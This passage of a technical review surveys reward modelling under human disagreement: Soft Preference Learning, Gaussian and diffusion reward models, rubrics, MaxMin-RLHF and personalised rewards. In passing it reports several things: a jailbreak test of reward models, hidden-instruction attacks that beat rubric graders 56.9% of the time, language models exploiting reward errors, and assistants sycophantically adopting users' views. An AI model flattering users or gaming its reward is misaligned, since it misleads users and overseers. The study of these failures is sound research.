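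In Population One, the rewards are 0.576 for P, 0 for H and −0.576 for G. If the starting model gives all three equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives P about 99.7% of the time. Average utility is 0.70, when it could have been 0.90. If the goal is average utility, concentrating on one response isn't itself the problem, because a model that gave H 99.7% of the time would be close to ideal.

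Concentration also removes variety that nobody objected to. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member, a model trained with DPO kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. If people have only a slight preference between two synonyms, training can make the model use one of them nearly all the time.

Slocum and colleagues propose a remedy called Soft Preference Learning. The KL penalty has two effects. It rewards entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, and it penalises answers that were improbable under the starting model. In ordinary RLHF both effects have strength β. The new method gives entropy its own strength, α, and the best policy becomes

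π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. When α is 1 and the starting model is neutral, a 70/30 split in preferences produces a 70/30 split in answers.

The experiments with Soft Preference Learning used 7-billion-parameter models from Mistral. The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, which makes each word more random and soon produces nonsense. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising the temperature of a DPO model, on all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. With 128 attempts at each problem, it beat ordinary DPO by 10% on the hardest problems in a school mathematics test set, but DPO did best on the easy and medium ones. On multiple-choice tests, the new method made the models' confidence match their accuracy more closely, with little change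 in accuracy.

The best results came from values of α between ordinary RLHF and full proportionality. Quality eventually fell as α increased, perhaps because some of the disagreement was noise. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one training dataset. Slocum and colleagues note that favouring the majority is useful when disagreement comes from mistakes. The right α therefore depends partly on how much of the disagreement is persistent, which we can't tell from ordinary labels.

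With more than two answers, even an α of 1 may not match people's first choices. In Population One, with a neutral starting model, the formula based on the Bradley–Terry rewards gives P 53% of the time, H 30% and G 17%, although H is nobody's favourite. That happens to raise average utility from 0.70 to 0.79.

Proportional answers also have a drawback when each person sees only one answer. If P and H were the only options and 70% of people preferred P, a model that gave P 70% of the time would give a randomly chosen person their preferred answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always gave P would do so 70% of the time. Proportional answers make more sense when people ask for several answers or use the model to learn what others think.

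## Reward models that output a distribution

A developer who wants to exclude answers that many people find worthless needs to know how utilities vary between people, and a mean doesn't show that. Some reward models therefore return a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Whether that distribution describes real disagreement depends on the training data, and comparisons alone give little information about that disagreement.

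### Ways to represent a distribution

The simplest version, a Gaussian reward model, returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer and assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. It predicts choices as if each answer's score were an independent random draw and the higher score won. The difference between two such draws is also normal, so

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

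where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The loss for a comparison that A won is minus the logarithm of this probability, and training adjusts the means and standard deviations to minimise the total. The formula goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry reward can express a close vote only by moving the two scores closer together. A Gaussian model can also widen the distributions. For example, if A's mean is 1 higher than B's, A wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but 64% of the time when both are 2.

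A normal curve has one peak, so it can't describe the scores of an answer that some people love and others hate. Categorical models can, because they give a separate probability to each score on a fixed list. Quantile models return the scores below which, say, 10%, 20% and 30% of the distribution lies. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object that categories are coarse and that estimated quantiles can be out of order, with the 20% point below the 10% point.

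Their own model produces sample ratings. In training, they add random noise to a known rating, and a small network learns to predict that noise, given the noisy rating and a language model's representation of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which leaves one plausible rating. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 ratings, and their distribution can have any shape.

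### Disagreement and scarce data

Scores can be spread out because people disagree or because the developer has too little data. Suppose a developer could ask people in Population One for their utility for P. The standard deviation between people is 0.46. After 100 replies, the standard error of the estimated mean is 0.046, and after 10,000 it is 0.0046. The spread from having too little data nearly vanishes, but the standard deviation between people is still 0.46.

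Developers usually estimate the uncertainty caused by scarce data by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and comparing their scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that gave different scores to the same answer despite having the same training data and settings, so the variation isn't evidence of human disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for measuring this uncertainty. It uses the uncertainty to give each score a confidence interval, and counts a prediction as confident when the intervals for the two answers being compared don't overlap. It finds that a reward model's size and starting point affect performance most.

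Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in 2023 to capture disagreement instead. They stress that its distributions need not shrink to a point even with unlimited data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures both kinds of spread, using variation within an ensemble to estimate uncertainty from scarce data and variation between repeated human annotations to estimate disagreement.

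Even a perfect measure of variation between labels would include people's inconsistency as well as their persistent disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues showed that anonymous forced choices can't separate the two.

### What comparisons reveal about variance

When 70% of people have one utility for an answer and 30% have another, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × the square of the gap between them. The gap for P in Population One is 1, so its variance is 0.21. H has no gap, and G's gap is 0.2. Population Two produces the same labels but has a different variance for H:

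| | P | H | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in Population One | 0.21 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Variance in Population Two | 0.21 | 0.0336 | 0.0084 |

No method that learns only from these labels can tell whether everyone values H equally.

A Gaussian model has further trouble with Population One, because it has three means and three standard deviations to fit to three win rates. Both of these solutions reproduce every win rate to within one percentage point:

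| | P | H | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solution: mean (standard deviation) | 0.524 (1) | 0 (0) | −0.005 (0.01) |
| Second solution: mean (standard deviation) | 0.005 (0) | 0 (0.01) | −0.524 (1) |

The divisive answer is P in the first solution and G in the second. P has the highest mean in both, because the Gaussian formula gives an answer a higher mean than any rival it beats in more than half of their comparisons. Adding a variance therefore doesn't correct the ranking.

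With more answers, the win rates outnumber the unknowns, and this ambiguity can disappear. Fang and colleagues prove that two others remain however many answers people compare. As with ordinary rewards, adding the same number to every mean leaves all predictions unchanged. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number also leaves them unchanged, so a developer can't tell from comparisons whether a standard deviation of 2 is large.

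Drawing the utilities independently is also unrealistic. In Population One, the people who value P most value G least. If we draw the two utilities independently from their true distributions and count ties as half, P beats G 60% of the time instead of 70%. A model that started with the correct distribution for every answer would therefore fit the labels badly, and training would move it away from those distributions.

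### An early test on mixed labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, people were asked to choose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't indicate which instruction people had been given.

They measured the effect of this missing information with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. The rest comes from the spread within each answer's distribution. For the true utilities in Population One, r² is only 0.09. A Gaussian model had an r² of 0.89 when trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 on both together. The drop suggests the model's output distributions reflected the conflict between the two instructions.

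Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change r², so the ambiguity of scale doesn't affect this comparison. But the r² values do depend on the form of the distribution. A categorical model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three datasets.

They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. For each prompt, each reward model scored one safe answer and one harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. With the categorical model, this rose to 32% when the researchers ranked answers by the mean of each distribution, but fell to 13% when they ranked them by the 1st percentile. A harmful answer can look excellent by one standard and terrible by the other, which gives it a wide distribution and a low 1st percentile.

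The categorical model's accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66% under the cautious rule, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these scores, so the result applies only to which answers the reward models preferred.

### Fixing the scale with anchors

Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity of scale by adding a different kind of label, called an anchor. Anchors record whether each answer's utility reaches a low threshold τ₁ and whether it reaches a higher threshold τ₂, much like grading the answer bad, normal or good.

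If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of reaching the two thresholds, the Gaussian assumption gives

Φ⁻¹(q₁) = (μ − τ₁)/s and Φ⁻¹(q₂) = (μ − τ₂)/s

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates μ, so

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and μ = τ₁ + s Φ⁻¹(q₁)

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. An answer that reaches them 84% and 50% of the time, respectively, has a mean and a standard deviation of about 1. One that reaches them 98% and 16% of the time has a mean of about 0.67 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. Fang and colleagues also prove that, under smoothness conditions, the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true ones at a rate set by whichever dataset is smaller, the comparisons or the anchors. In simulations with known utilities, the anchored model recovered both the means and the standard deviations.

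The proof needs the Gaussian assumption. In Population One, 70% of people value P above 0.25, and the same 70% value it above 0.75. The two probabilities are equal, so the formula for s divides by zero. Anchor questions would still be informative if people answered them on a common scale, because everyone in Population One would place H above 0.75 and nobody in Population Two would.

In the experiments on real data, however, Fang and colleagues took the anchors from a reward model called Skywork and two DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each source gave an answer one score, so the answer was either above a threshold or below it. The proof instead assumes that each label comes from a random draw of the answer's utility. The fitted standard deviation may therefore partly reflect how hard a judge's score is to predict,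 rather than how much people disagree.

The anchored models predicted preferences better on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. After training on the MultiPref dataset, where several people had judged each pair, a Bradley–Terry model with 3 billion parameters scored 71.7%, a plain Gaussian model 73.2%, and the anchored versions 78.4% to 82.1%. With HelpSteer3, another dataset with several judgements per pair, Bradley–Terry scored 79.4%, the plain Gaussian model 78.7%, and the anchored versions 79.9% to 83.8%. The plain Gaussian model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry, which supports the argument that a variance is of little use without something to identify it.

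But the models that supplied the anchors scored between 81.7% and 93.1% on the same test, and the baselines did not use their judgements, so some of the improvement may come from copying the judgements of these stronger models. On a second test, based on human preferences, the Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref scored 59.3%, and the version anchored by the smaller DeepSeek model scored 58.2%.

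Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a language model. With the plain Gaussian reward, quality soon fell as the language model exploited errors in the reward, but with the anchored versions it remained stable. A separate reward model scored the quality, so this too is indirect evidence about what people would prefer.

### Learning from ratings

Ratings give more direct evidence of spread, because several people can score the same answer. Wang and colleagues examined HelpSteer2-Disagreements, in which annotators rated answers from 0 to 4. On helpfulness, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of answers, and 24% of answers received both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, annotators preferred opposite answers overall in 46% of pairs, but they agreed completely on harmlessness for 87% of the examples. Disagreement evidently depends a great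 deal on what annotators are asked to judge, though these figures include some careless ratings.

They compared their diffusion model's samples with the human ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which is how many rating points, on average, one distribution must be moved to match the other. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a point estimate. A baseline that predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every answer also scored 1.03, so the diffusion model had learned something about individual answers. However, an average error of 0.8 points is still large on a five-point scale. For correctness, the diffusion model again had the smallest Wasserstein distance, but the overall distribution baseline did slightly better on the other two measures.

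The model also produced several separate peaks more often when people disagreed. It did so for 63% of the answers with both low and high helpfulness ratings and 38% of the answers whose ratings differed by at most one point, so several peaks are weak evidence that a particular answer is divisive.

This model learned from ratings. Wang and colleagues trained another version on comparisons, which have no ratings, so they gave the winner of every pair a score of 0.5 and the loser −0.5. They also added a Bradley–Terry term to the loss.

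If we apply this substitution to Population One and leave out the Bradley–Terry term, P scores +0.5 in 70% of its comparisons and −0.5 in the rest. H gets each score half the time, and G scores +0.5 in 30% of its comparisons and −0.5 in the rest. The means are 0.2 for P, 0 for H and −0.2 for G, which are the Borda scores minus a half. The variances are 0.21, 0.25 and 0.21, so H has the widest distribution even though it is the only answer that everyone values the same amount. These distributions describe how often an answer wins rather than how much people value it.

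### Cautious scores

To train a language model or choose an answer, a developer usually has to turn the distribution back into one number. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious way of doing so:

cautious score = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here r is a random score from the answer's distribution. The formula comes from imagining an adversary who can shift the distribution towards low scores but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence. The result approaches the mean as β grows, because the adversary can barely shift the distribution, and approaches the lowest possible score as β nears zero. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use the same β as the KL penalty in training, though they note that the two could differ.

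If a developer somehow knew the true utilities and set β to 0.1, the scores would be:

| | P | H | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population One, mean | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Population One, cautious score | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Population Two, mean | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Population Two, cautious score | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

H ranks first in Population One with or without caution. In Population Two, caution changes the choice from P to H, which is better for the minority but lowers average utility from 0.70 to 0.38.

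Hahami and colleagues designed the formula for errors in the reward model, where caution protects against answers that the model overrates. When the spread comes from disagreement between people, the same formula gives extra weight to those who like an answer least. That may be a good policy, but it is a decision about whose interests count, and a developer who doesn't separate disagreement from model error makes that decision without noticing.

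The normal approximation can also produce scores that are far too low. It gives P a score of −0.35, although nobody values P below zero. Hahami and colleagues warn about this problem and about estimating the variance from a few models. With an ensemble of five, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance.

### Detecting doubt and ranking answers

Wang and colleagues tried two uses of their distributions. In one, the reward model abstained on the 30% of cases where it was most uncertain. For choices among several answers, they measured uncertainty by the probability that a random score for the second-ranked answer exceeded one for the top-ranked answer, and for comparisons of two answers, by how evenly matched the two were. Accuracy on the remaining cases rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points on PPE Correctness, a benchmark with checkable answers, and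 by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

In the other test, the model had to choose an answer every time, and the researchers ranked answers by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. This improved the results by less than 0.2 points on PPE and by at most 0.38 points on RMB.

Abstention is easier because it only requires finding the cases where the model is likely to be wrong, not correcting them. On RMB's helpfulness comparisons, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% on the cases kept, so it was about 64% on the cases dropped. Someone still has to decide those. A small gap between two scalar rewards can also indicate doubt, and *RewardUQ* notes that some researchers use it this way. Wang and colleagues didn't include that baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the gain requires a distribution.

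Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean reward doesn't change the ranking if every answer has the same standard deviation. For two answers to swap places, the one with the higher mean must also have the larger standard deviation, and the difference between the standard deviations must exceed 2.5 times the gap between the means. The swap helps only if the answer with the narrower distribution is better.

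The penalty was also mild. For a normal distribution, it amounts to ranking answers by their 34th percentile, while the jailbreak test used the 1st. Every pair in that test also contained an answer likely to score differently under the two standards, so a cautious ranking had more to correct. On PPE, most of the spread presumably reflects the model's uncertainty about which answer is correct, not differences in people's values.

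*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proposes another cautious approach, choosing the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated reward. That bound rises towards the estimate as data accumulate, so it protects against errors from scarce data but not against choosing an answer that a minority dislikes.

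### Averaging back to a scalar

When Wang and colleagues trained a language model with their reward, they averaged the 32 samples, then averaged the resulting 19 attribute scores into one number. The language model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for versions trained with two scalar reward models. The training never used the spread of the samples, so any real advantage must come from a better average. A reward model can also estimate the average well without outputting a distribution. On six measures of reward-model accuracy, the diffusion model averaged 66.2%, while Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model of about the same size trained on far more data, averaged 76.9%.

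If the goal is to maximize average utility and the distributions are accurate, a developer needs only the mean of each distribution. But P in Population One has the same mean as an answer that everyone values at 0.70. A developer who kept only the means couldn't apply a rule against answers that more than 10% of people value at 0, or ask for a second opinion on divisive answers.

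## Reward models with several attributes or several groups

A distribution of scores can show that 30% of people find an answer worthless, but not who they are or what they object to. Suppose a model answers ten prompts, and 30% of people find each answer worthless. If they are the same people every time, 30% of people get nothing from any of the ten answers. If it is a new random 30% each time, only about six people in a million get nothing from all ten. The ten distributions are the same in both cases, but separate scores for each group would distinguish the two cases.

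An answer's scores may vary widely because it is unsafe or because it is rude, and those faults need different corrections. Some reward models therefore return a vector, with a separate score for each attribute, group or person.

### Scores for attributes

UltraFeedback is a dataset of answers that language models rated from 1 to 5 for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Developers often convert the ratings into comparisons before training. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out that a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

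Their reward model, ArmoRM, learns from the ratings directly. They took an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and added a layer that predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network, the gate, reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. The weights can't be negative and add up to one. The reward is

r(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) × sᵢ(x, y), summed over the attributes i

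where sᵢ is the score for attribute i and gᵢ is its weight. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and another scores 0.4 and 1.0. If the prompt is about explosives and the gate puts 80% of the weight on safety, the second answer wins by 0.88 to 0.34. If safety gets only 5% of the weight, the first wins by 0.87 to 0.43.

Most of the attribute scores rose with an answer's length, so the researchers subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each to remove the correlation. They then trained the gate on comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. ArmoRM's final output is therefore still a scalar fitted to pooled choices, and its weights depend on the prompt but not on the person asking. One advantage of the reward's form is that an answer that beats another on every adjusted attribute always gets the higher reward, which ordinary reward fitting doesn't guarantee.

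On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it started from. It did much better on reasoning and difficult conversations but slightly worse on easy ones. ArmoRM was also trained on additional ratings and comparisons, so we can't tell from these scores how much the separate attributes helped.

A later experiment comes closer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attached two outputs to one language model, a single score that learned from comparisons and a set of attribute scores that learned from ratings. They trained the outputs separately and then together. With a 2-billion-parameter model, 400,000 comparisons and the UltraFeedback ratings, they got these results on RewardBench:

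| Training data | Score used to rank answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Single score | 68.2 |
| Ratings | Average of the attributes | 50.6 |
| Both | Single score | 72.8 |
| Both | Average of the attributes | 63.6 |

With a small model, the attributes alone did little better than guessing. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they reached 76.3 alone and 80.7 with joint training, so the small model's size partly explains the low result.

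In both joint-training rows, the ratings and comparisons shape the same internal representation, and the best result comes from ignoring the attribute scores after training. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they trained language models on these rewards. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges to rate the language model's answers. With an ordinary reward, these ratings rose and then fell during training. With the jointly trained reward, they kept rising, and the single score worked about as well as an average that included the attributes. These results are good evidence that detailed ratings are useful training data, but they don't show that a reward model has to output them separately.

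### Rubrics and checklists

A fixed list of attributes can't include everything that matters for every prompt. Rubrics avoid this by using different criteria for each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria per prompt, and had another language model judge whether each answer met them. One version of their reward is

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ, summed over the criteria j

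where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a listed mistake is worth 0.9.

Adding up scores on separate criteria lets minor merits make up for a serious omission. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might have one essential criterion (telling the person to call an ambulance) with a weight of 1, two important ones weighted 0.7 each, and three optional ones weighted 0.3 each. An answer that meets every criterion except the essential one scores 2.3/3.3, or 0.70, while an answer that mentions the ambulance and meets one important criterion scores only 0.52. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, describes systems that prevent this with vetoes. It also cites work on criteria that make sense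 only when an answer has met an earlier one, a dependency that a plain weighted sum ignores.

Gunjal and colleagues' other version shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for one overall rating. It did better than the weighted sum overall, though they note that explicit weights are easier to interpret. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations that come with rubrics written by physicians:

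| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

On HealthBench, a reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 percentage points, and a rubric made from a reference answer added 12. HealthBench grades by rubric, which may favour models trained with rubrics, but a separate test on multiple-choice science questions also showed a relative gain of up to 7% over direct ratings.

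Another experiment used the same judge with and without a list. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), researchers used a 72-billion-parameter model to turn 130,000 user instructions into lists of yes-or-no questions. The model then scored two answers on each question, with help from small programs for checks such as counting words. The weighted average decided which answer was "chosen" for DPO. The researchers also trained models using the same judge without a checklist, and using two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM:

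| Source of the labels | FollowBench: all constraints met | AlpacaEval: win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4% | 36.2% |
| Checklist | 75.3% | 37.1% |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3% | 33.4% |
| Skywork (single score) | 69.5% | 41.5% |
| ArmoRM | 70.4% | 38.1% |

Checklists were best for following detailed instructions, which are what they list, but the single score was clearly better for general conversation. Checklists predicted preferences less accurately than either reward model on RewardBench, particularly for safety, so accuracy on that benchmark is a poor guide to how useful a reward will be in training.

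The researchers used the checklist scores to discard pairs of similar answers, but DPO then received one chosen and one rejected answer per pair, so the separate scores didn't reach the language model.

Written judgements also record reasons that training may not use. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one model that writes a rubric and another that reasons through it before picking an answer. Developers train both to agree with recorded preferences. A person can see from the reasoning which criterion decided the result, but a correct verdict earns the same reward whatever reasons the model gives.

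### What a list of criteria misses

Chen and colleagues report a theorem that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true reward that the list fails to predict at all. For example, a list that covers only politeness and length can't predict a reward that depends on accuracy when accuracy is unrelated to both. They use the theorem first to argue against scalar rewards and later to argue that rubrics are limited. The second use seems more apt, since the theorem is about lists of criteria.

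Who writes the rubric also matters. According to the survey, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27% on one set of difficult comparisons. On another test, carelessly generated rubrics reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 55.6% to 42.9%. Models writing rubrics tend to list visible features such as format and length, and to overlook whether a task is feasible or safe. Gunjal and colleagues' model-written rubrics did as well as human ones, but only when the model could see a reference answer.

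Experts may recognise quality that their own criteria miss. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to produce answers of three quality levels for 30 legal tasks. Practising attorneys scored the answers with rubrics written by legal experts, and also compared the answers in pairs. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the comparisons (1 would be perfect) and 0.150 for the rubric scores. Scoring with rubrics also took more than twice as long. The gap was smaller for individual judgements, where 67% of comparisons and 54% of rubric scores matched the intended order.

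The researchers set the intended order through their prompts to the model, although an attorney with over 30 years of experience had reviewed the approach. Even so, one-bit comparisons gave more information about quality than detailed scores did in this test, which counts against the view that more numbers always preserve more information.

Comparisons and criteria can also work together. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, notes that a judge that used a rubric to compare answers did as well on US exams as one that used the rubric to grade each answer separately. *Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes a similar method for training, because scoring each answer alone limits how finely a judge can distinguish good answers and makes the reward easier to exploit. Explicit criteria don't prevent manipulation, however. *SoK* reports that attacks on rubric-based graders using instructions hidden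 in answers succeeded 56.9% of the time.

### Scores for groups

Attribute scores describe an answer but not whom it serves, so a developer also needs a score for each group. In Population One, the pairs of scores, with the majority's first, are (1.0, 0) for P, (0.9, 0.9) for H and (0.8, 1.0) for G. If the two groups' weights add up to one, H has the highest total whenever the majority's weight is between 0.5 and 0.9, which matches the earlier range of weights for individuals. H also wins under maximin, which picks the answer with the highest score for the worse-off group. People who disagree about the exact weight, or about whether to use weights at all, can still agree on H. A single averaged score would not show how widely the choice is supported.

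*MaxMin-RLHF* combines maximin with groups that an algorithm finds from people's choices. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with several reward models and repeat two steps:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that gives their recorded choices the highest probability.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it.

They then train one language model on all the rewards. At each stage they find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

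Chakraborty and colleagues first showed what happens with a single reward. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes, and varied the ratio between them:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on the majority's choices | Accuracy on the minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

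Even when the majority outnumbered the minority by only 2 to 1, the reward predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. The paper's algorithm, set to find two groups, assigned every simulated user to the correct one after four rounds. The resulting language model beat its starting version 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. The corresponding figures for a model trained on a single reward were 56.0% and 52.0% with equal groups, and 55.1% and 45.1% with a 10 to 1 split. These figures come from 50 prompts judged by GPT-4, so small differences mean little. The clustering test also appears to have used groups of equal size, which are easier to find than a small minority.

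In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. One review could satisfy both groups because neither minded what the other wanted. This may not be possible when groups want opposite things.

Protecting the worse-off group can also greatly reduce average utility. In Population Two, the pairs are (1.0, 0) for P, (0.5, 0.1) for H and (0, 0.2) for G. MaxMin-RLHF compares each group's average reward over the whole policy, so with the true utilities and no KL penalty it could give G five times in six and P otherwise, leaving each group with an average utility of 0.17. Always giving P would raise the average over everyone to 0.70 but leave the minority with a utility of 0.

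The true utilities aren't available either. Even perfect clustering would recover only each group's ranking, which is the same in Populations One and Two, and comparisons don't show how well off people are. Chakraborty and colleagues' method is therefore more reliable for identifying who disagrees than for identifying who is badly off.

Maximin's choice also depends on how finely developers divide people into groups. Suppose one person in a thousand in Population One values P and H at 0 and G at 0.1. If developers treat that person as a separate group, maximin switches from H to G, even though 70% of people would prefer H. With only the two original groups, the same person would have almost no influence.

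### Scores for individuals

A separate reward model for each person would remove the need to define groups, but few people provide enough labels to train one reliably. A pooled model has plenty of data but assumes that everyone has the same preferences. *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off.

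Park and colleagues' main solution is to learn a representation of answers from everyone's comparisons, then use it to fit a separate reward for each person. If the representation reduces an answer to five useful features, a personal reward needs only five weights. Labels on 20 pairs could plausibly be enough to fit five weights, but not a weight for each of the thousands of numbers in a language model's own representation. Park and colleagues prove bounds on how much data the method needs, and show that the representation improves when the people who supply comparisons are diverse. They also analyse a version that clusters people and trains one reward per cluster.

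If developers need one model for everyone, they can combine the personal rewards. Park and colleagues consider sums and leximin, which extends maximin by breaking ties in favour of the next worst-off person. If one answer gives two people rewards of 0.9 and 0.9 and another gives them 0.9 and 1.0, the answers tie under maximin, but the second ranks higher under leximin. Park and colleagues also propose collecting probabilities instead of forced choices, with a mechanism that gives people a reason to report them truthfully.

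Personal rewards let a model serve people who want opposite things by giving them different answers. But people may also reward a model for agreeing with them. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a system can represent every view across its users while showing each user only their own. They tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o changed their positions on contested questions because of reasons or pressure. Both tended to follow the user's view and rarely gave a principled basis for changing their own. The tests were small, with 198 and 100 cases, and somebody had to decide which reasons counted as principled.

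That study looked at ordinary assistants, so it doesn't show that personal rewards make flattery worse. The risk still seems real, because a personal reward learned only from choices can't separate a taste for short answers from a taste for agreement. Attribute scores are a partial remedy, since a developer could let each person set the weights on length and tone but keep the weight on accuracy the same for everyone.

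### Compromises that weighted sums miss

Vamplew and colleagues' objection that weighted sums of objectives miss some good compromises applies to groups and individuals too. In Population Two, H is the only answer that both groups value above zero. Yet no weight makes H the sole winner, because its scores are exactly halfway between those of P and G. If H were slightly worse, at (0.45, 0.09), it would never even tie for first:

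| Weight on the majority | P | H | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | **0.18** |
| 0.17 | **0.17** | 0.15 | **0.17** |
| 0.30 | **0.30** | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.34 | 0.06 |

Plotting each answer's two scores on a graph shows why. A weighted sum picks the point that a straight line touches first as it moves in from the upper right, and the weights set the line's slope. If a point lies in a dent between two others, the line always reaches one of its neighbours first. In Population One, H lies on an outward bulge, so a wide range of weights selects it. H would lie in a dent only if the minority's utility for it dropped below 0.5.

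A dent matters most when each answer has to be acceptable on its own. A policy that gives P half the time and G half the time has average scores of (0.5, 0.1), which is better for both groups than the weakened H. But every answer it gives is worthless to one of the groups. To avoid that, a developer needs another rule, such as maximin applied to each answer or a minimum score for each group. These rules need the separate scores, since a weighted total of 0.34 doesn't show whether either group has fallen below the minimum.

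### Values that resist comparison

Perhaps no rule should rank every pair of answers. Suppose someone asks for feedback on a poem and gets two replies, one kinder and the other more candid. A thoughtful judge may be unable to say which is better, yet not consider them equally good. If they were equally good, making the kinder reply slightly more useful would make it the better one, but often the judge still can't choose.

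In 1962 Robert Aumann extended expected utility theory to such incomplete preferences by dropping the completeness axiom and keeping versions of the others. He proved that there is still a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to whichever of two lotteries a person prefers. But a higher expected utility doesn't always mean that the person prefers that lottery, because the function also gives different numbers to lotteries the person can't rank. A scalar can therefore agree with every preference a person has and still add others, and nobody can tell from the scalar which ones were added.

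In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of utility functions can represent preferences that leave some options incomparable. If the preferences satisfy independence and a continuity condition, lottery A is at least as good as lottery B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. If some functions give A the higher expected utility and others give it to B, the two lotteries are incomparable.

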